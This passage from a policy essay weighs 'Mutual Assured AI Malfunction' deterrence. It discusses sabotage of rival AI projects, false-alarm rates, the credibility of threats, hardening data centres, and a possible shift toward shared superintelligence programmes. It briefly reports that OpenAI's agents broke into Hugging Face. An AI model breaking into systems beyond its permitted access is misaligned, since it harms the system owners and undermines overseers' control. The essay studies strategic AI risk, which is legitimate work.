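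The rival also has to notice the danger in time. Suppose its spies need three months to detect a recursion, its government needs two months to decide what to do, and each of four rounds of escalation takes a month. The whole sequence takes nine months, so there is time for every step if a recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence. If it takes six months, there is time for only one round of escalation, and a frightened government might start with the most destructive option. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time at months to years, while MIRI notes that others think a recursion could be too fast for anyone to respond.

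AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. If there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has started a recursion, and analysts would spot 90 percent of real recursions but mistake ordinary research for one 10 percent of the time, only 32 percent of their alarms would be correct. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

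Hendrycks and Khoja say poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects may feel more pressure to act on an uncertain alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect inspections to reduce this uncertainty, and the original paper suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening unrelated targets, but that would be much closer to blackmail.

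MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could then see a violation sooner and with less spying, and past rivals have found it easiest to limit what they could count from a distance. But a limit that early would delay many uses of AI that nobody fears.

### An attack that works and a threat that others believe

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, because a developer can repair the damage or continue elsewhere. Its essay describes strategy games in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, though more slowly.

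Sabotage might delay a leader enough to keep rivals level, even if it can't prevent superintelligence. A leader that is four months ahead and loses four months is no longer ahead. But if the leader strikes back and sets the follower back four months too, the follower is still four months behind. Sabotage can keep the two level only if the leader loses more time than the follower.

An attack large enough to stop a project might be too dangerous to attempt. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the leading country could deter sabotage. The 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk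 of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state could show its resolve by starting with mild measures and gradually escalating. A rival that kept going would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal what it wanted. They also say the threat can work even if the victim doesn't know who attacked, since the risk of sabotage can deter by itself.

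This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that early sabotage could serve as a warning. A warning is useful only if the victim knows who sent it and why. If a training run failed for no obvious reason, the cause might be China, Russia, criminals or a software fault. It might even be an AI agent, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. A government that guessed wrong could retaliate against an innocent country.

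Governments would also have to overcome their reluctance to attack civilian research. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is a normal activity, unlike firing missiles at data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials recognise the danger, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so in a conflict that had already begun, so the attacks are weak evidence that a state would start a war to stop AI research.

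Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what would tempt states to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their research that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. This makes it hard to advise governments, because leaders also need that belief before they will negotiate.

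IAPS's analysis gives rough probabilities for the main steps, assuming the United States leads. It gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, the analysis gives a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and the result would fall to 15 percent if each of the three were 10 points lower, or rise to 39 percent if each were 10 points higher.

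### A reward for holding back

A state has little reason to obey a threat if it would lose as much by obeying as by defying it. Rehman and colleagues argue that this is true of MAIM, because a state loses its project whether it stops the work itself or a rival destroys it.

Suppose a state gets 100 if its project survives sabotage and nothing if it doesn't. If holding back is worth 10, the state does better to continue whenever the project has more than a 10 percent chance of surviving. If a deal guarantees it 40 for holding back, it does better to continue only when that chance is above 40 percent. A rival can therefore make its threat more effective by offering the state more for holding back, even if it gets no better at sabotage.

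Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states should limit the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all a recursion, so that a rival can still develop AI in safer ways. This works if the safer ways provide most of what the rival wants, but less well if the rival's leaders want dominance or think that someone else will start a recursion if they don't.

Each side would also need to know that the other was holding back. IAPS expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But it thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American limits. MIRI likewise suggests that future research should consider combining threats with credible assurances that the parties will share the benefits.

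These exchanges would amount to a pact, which an American president might find hard to accept because opponents could call it giving in to blackmail. IAPS notes that the government could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

### Protecting projects instead of exposing them

Since Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply in September 2025, two of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM have developed alternatives that rely on making AI projects harder to attack. Under Mazarr's proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also watch China closely, keep up in AI, prepare its society for accidents and misuse, and hide, disperse and protect parts of its AI infrastructure.

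*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends greater resilience, partly because it would not disrupt American progress. Both plans draw on the Cold War, when each superpower could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither had much to gain by attacking first.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, there may never be a moment when one country is about to dominate the others, and sabotage would risk war without preventing a greater danger. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is also sceptical, and cites MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI's effect on deterrence.

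Under MAIM, data centres should remain easy to disrupt, whereas Mazarr wants them to withstand attack. IAPS notes that supporters of MAIM might want data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and might not want them to have the strongest cybersecurity. If progress is gradual, Mazarr's approach removes a reason to strike first. But if an intelligence recursion is possible, it would protect the project that other countries most needed to stop.

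Protection would also weaken the follower's position in negotiations. In the earlier example, where each side loses 20 from hostilities, the follower gains by attacking only if the attack has more than a 50 percent chance of working. If better protection reduced that chance from 60 to 45 percent, the follower's threat would no longer be believable. With less reason to fear an attack, the leader would also have less reason to offer the follower anything.

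### From mutual threat to a shared programme

Fear of attack also gives the leading developer or state a reason to build AI jointly with its rivals. If they might attack before it reached superintelligence, it could not rely on its lead, so it should prefer a shared programme that they would have no reason to destroy.

The weak point is the last step, because a leader could also reassure its rivals by stopping its most dangerous work and letting inspectors confirm that it had stopped. That would be much less than sharing control, but it would satisfy a rival that mainly wanted to avoid being dominated. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation", but the cooperation they describe consists of inspections and enforceable agreements. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify.

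Such a standoff could last, judging by the Cold War, when the two superpowers limited their weapons but never put them under joint control. AI powers with a similar ability to stop each other might settle for a long pause, each keeping its own laboratories and watching the other for cheating. Wildeford and Delaney note that such a pause would lock in the current balance of power, which the United States might not want.

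A shared programme would become more attractive if both sides wanted superintelligence and expected a pause to fail, for example because training might become cheap enough to hide. But hidden projects would also be harder to sabotage, so the follower would lose bargaining power just as a shared programme became more useful. If the leader expected this, it would have a reason to delay the talks.

Deterrence could also lead to war before the rivals reached any deal. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. A programme shared only by the United States and China could increase this risk, because Russia would then face one project with the resources of both. To remove the motive for an attack, the two countries would have to offer Russia something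 it valued and could trust them to deliver.

The threat of sabotage also gives every developer a reason to work where rivals can't see. Wildeford and Delaney describe how projects could move underground or spread across many sites. In the earlier illustration, if secrecy cut the detection rate for real recursions to 50 percent and doubled the false alarm rate to 20 percent, only 12 percent of alarms would be correct. Governments would then be more likely to attack harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. They would also find it harder to join a shared programme, since each would need to be sure that the others had no secret programme.
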